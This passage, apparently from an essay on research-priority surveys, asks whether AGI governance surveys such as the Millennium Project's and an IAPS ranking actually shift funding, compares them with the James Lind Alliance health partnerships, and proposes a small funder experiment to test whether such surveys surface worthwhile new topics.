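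The asthma partnership's breathing exercises are more persuasive evidence, although they are a single case. The researcher said that the subject would never have come up without the partnership, and a count can't show what would have happened without it. The researcher could still be wrong, because others might eventually have proposed the subject.

Health partnerships also have a route to funding that AGI surveys lack. The National Institute for Health and Care Research, the main public funder of health research in England, supports the James Lind Alliance and has invited applications on its partnerships' priorities. A research commissioner therefore expects each partnership's list, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had to publish theirs and hope that a funder would read it.

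An error in the IAPS ranking allows a small test like the one above. The published shortlist included two areas that missed the cut and left out two that qualified. If funders relied on the shortlist, the two areas included by mistake should have gained more funding since 2025 than the two left out. Four areas are too few to settle the question, especially since AI safety funding depends on many other things, but the comparison would take little work.

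### Legitimizing plans or finding neglected topics

A cynical reading is that organizers run these surveys to gain support for what they already want to do, and several facts about the Millennium Project fit that reading. Its leaders were calling for a UN convention and a special session before the AGI panel existed. The first UN recommendation in the Delphi report had been rated lowest of 41 proposals. José Jaime Villalobos, a member of the AGI panel, has since led work on a draft treaty at the Future of Life Institute, which helped pay for the study's first phase.

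The proposals may still be good, and the organizers may have been sincere. People who have thought about a problem for years will naturally have proposals before they run a survey, and an official may need evidence of outside support before raising an unfamiliar subject. The Council of Presidents wanted a report on AGI because, in its view, other international bodies had concentrated on narrower AI. In that sense, Glenn's study helped bring a neglected topic to the UN, but the organizers had started with that topic, and the respondents' ratings had little to do with its reaching the UN.

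The best evidence that surveys can uncover neglected topics comes from medicine, where patients raised subjects that researchers had overlooked. AGI surveys have also turned up such subjects, including the former OECD official's question about life after a moratorium and the Delphi comments on what would prove alignment. But the Millennium Project had no way to pass unexpected answers like these to people who could fund work on them.

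A funder could test whether a survey finds worthwhile new topics and whether it changes what gets funded. Before the survey began, the funder would publish the topics it already planned to support. It would then promise a small part of its budget, say 5% (or $2 million of a $40 million program), to the highest-ranked topics not on that list. If the survey produced no worthwhile new topics, the funder would learn that its existing plans covered what respondents cared about. If it did produce some, everyone could see which grants would not otherwise have been made.
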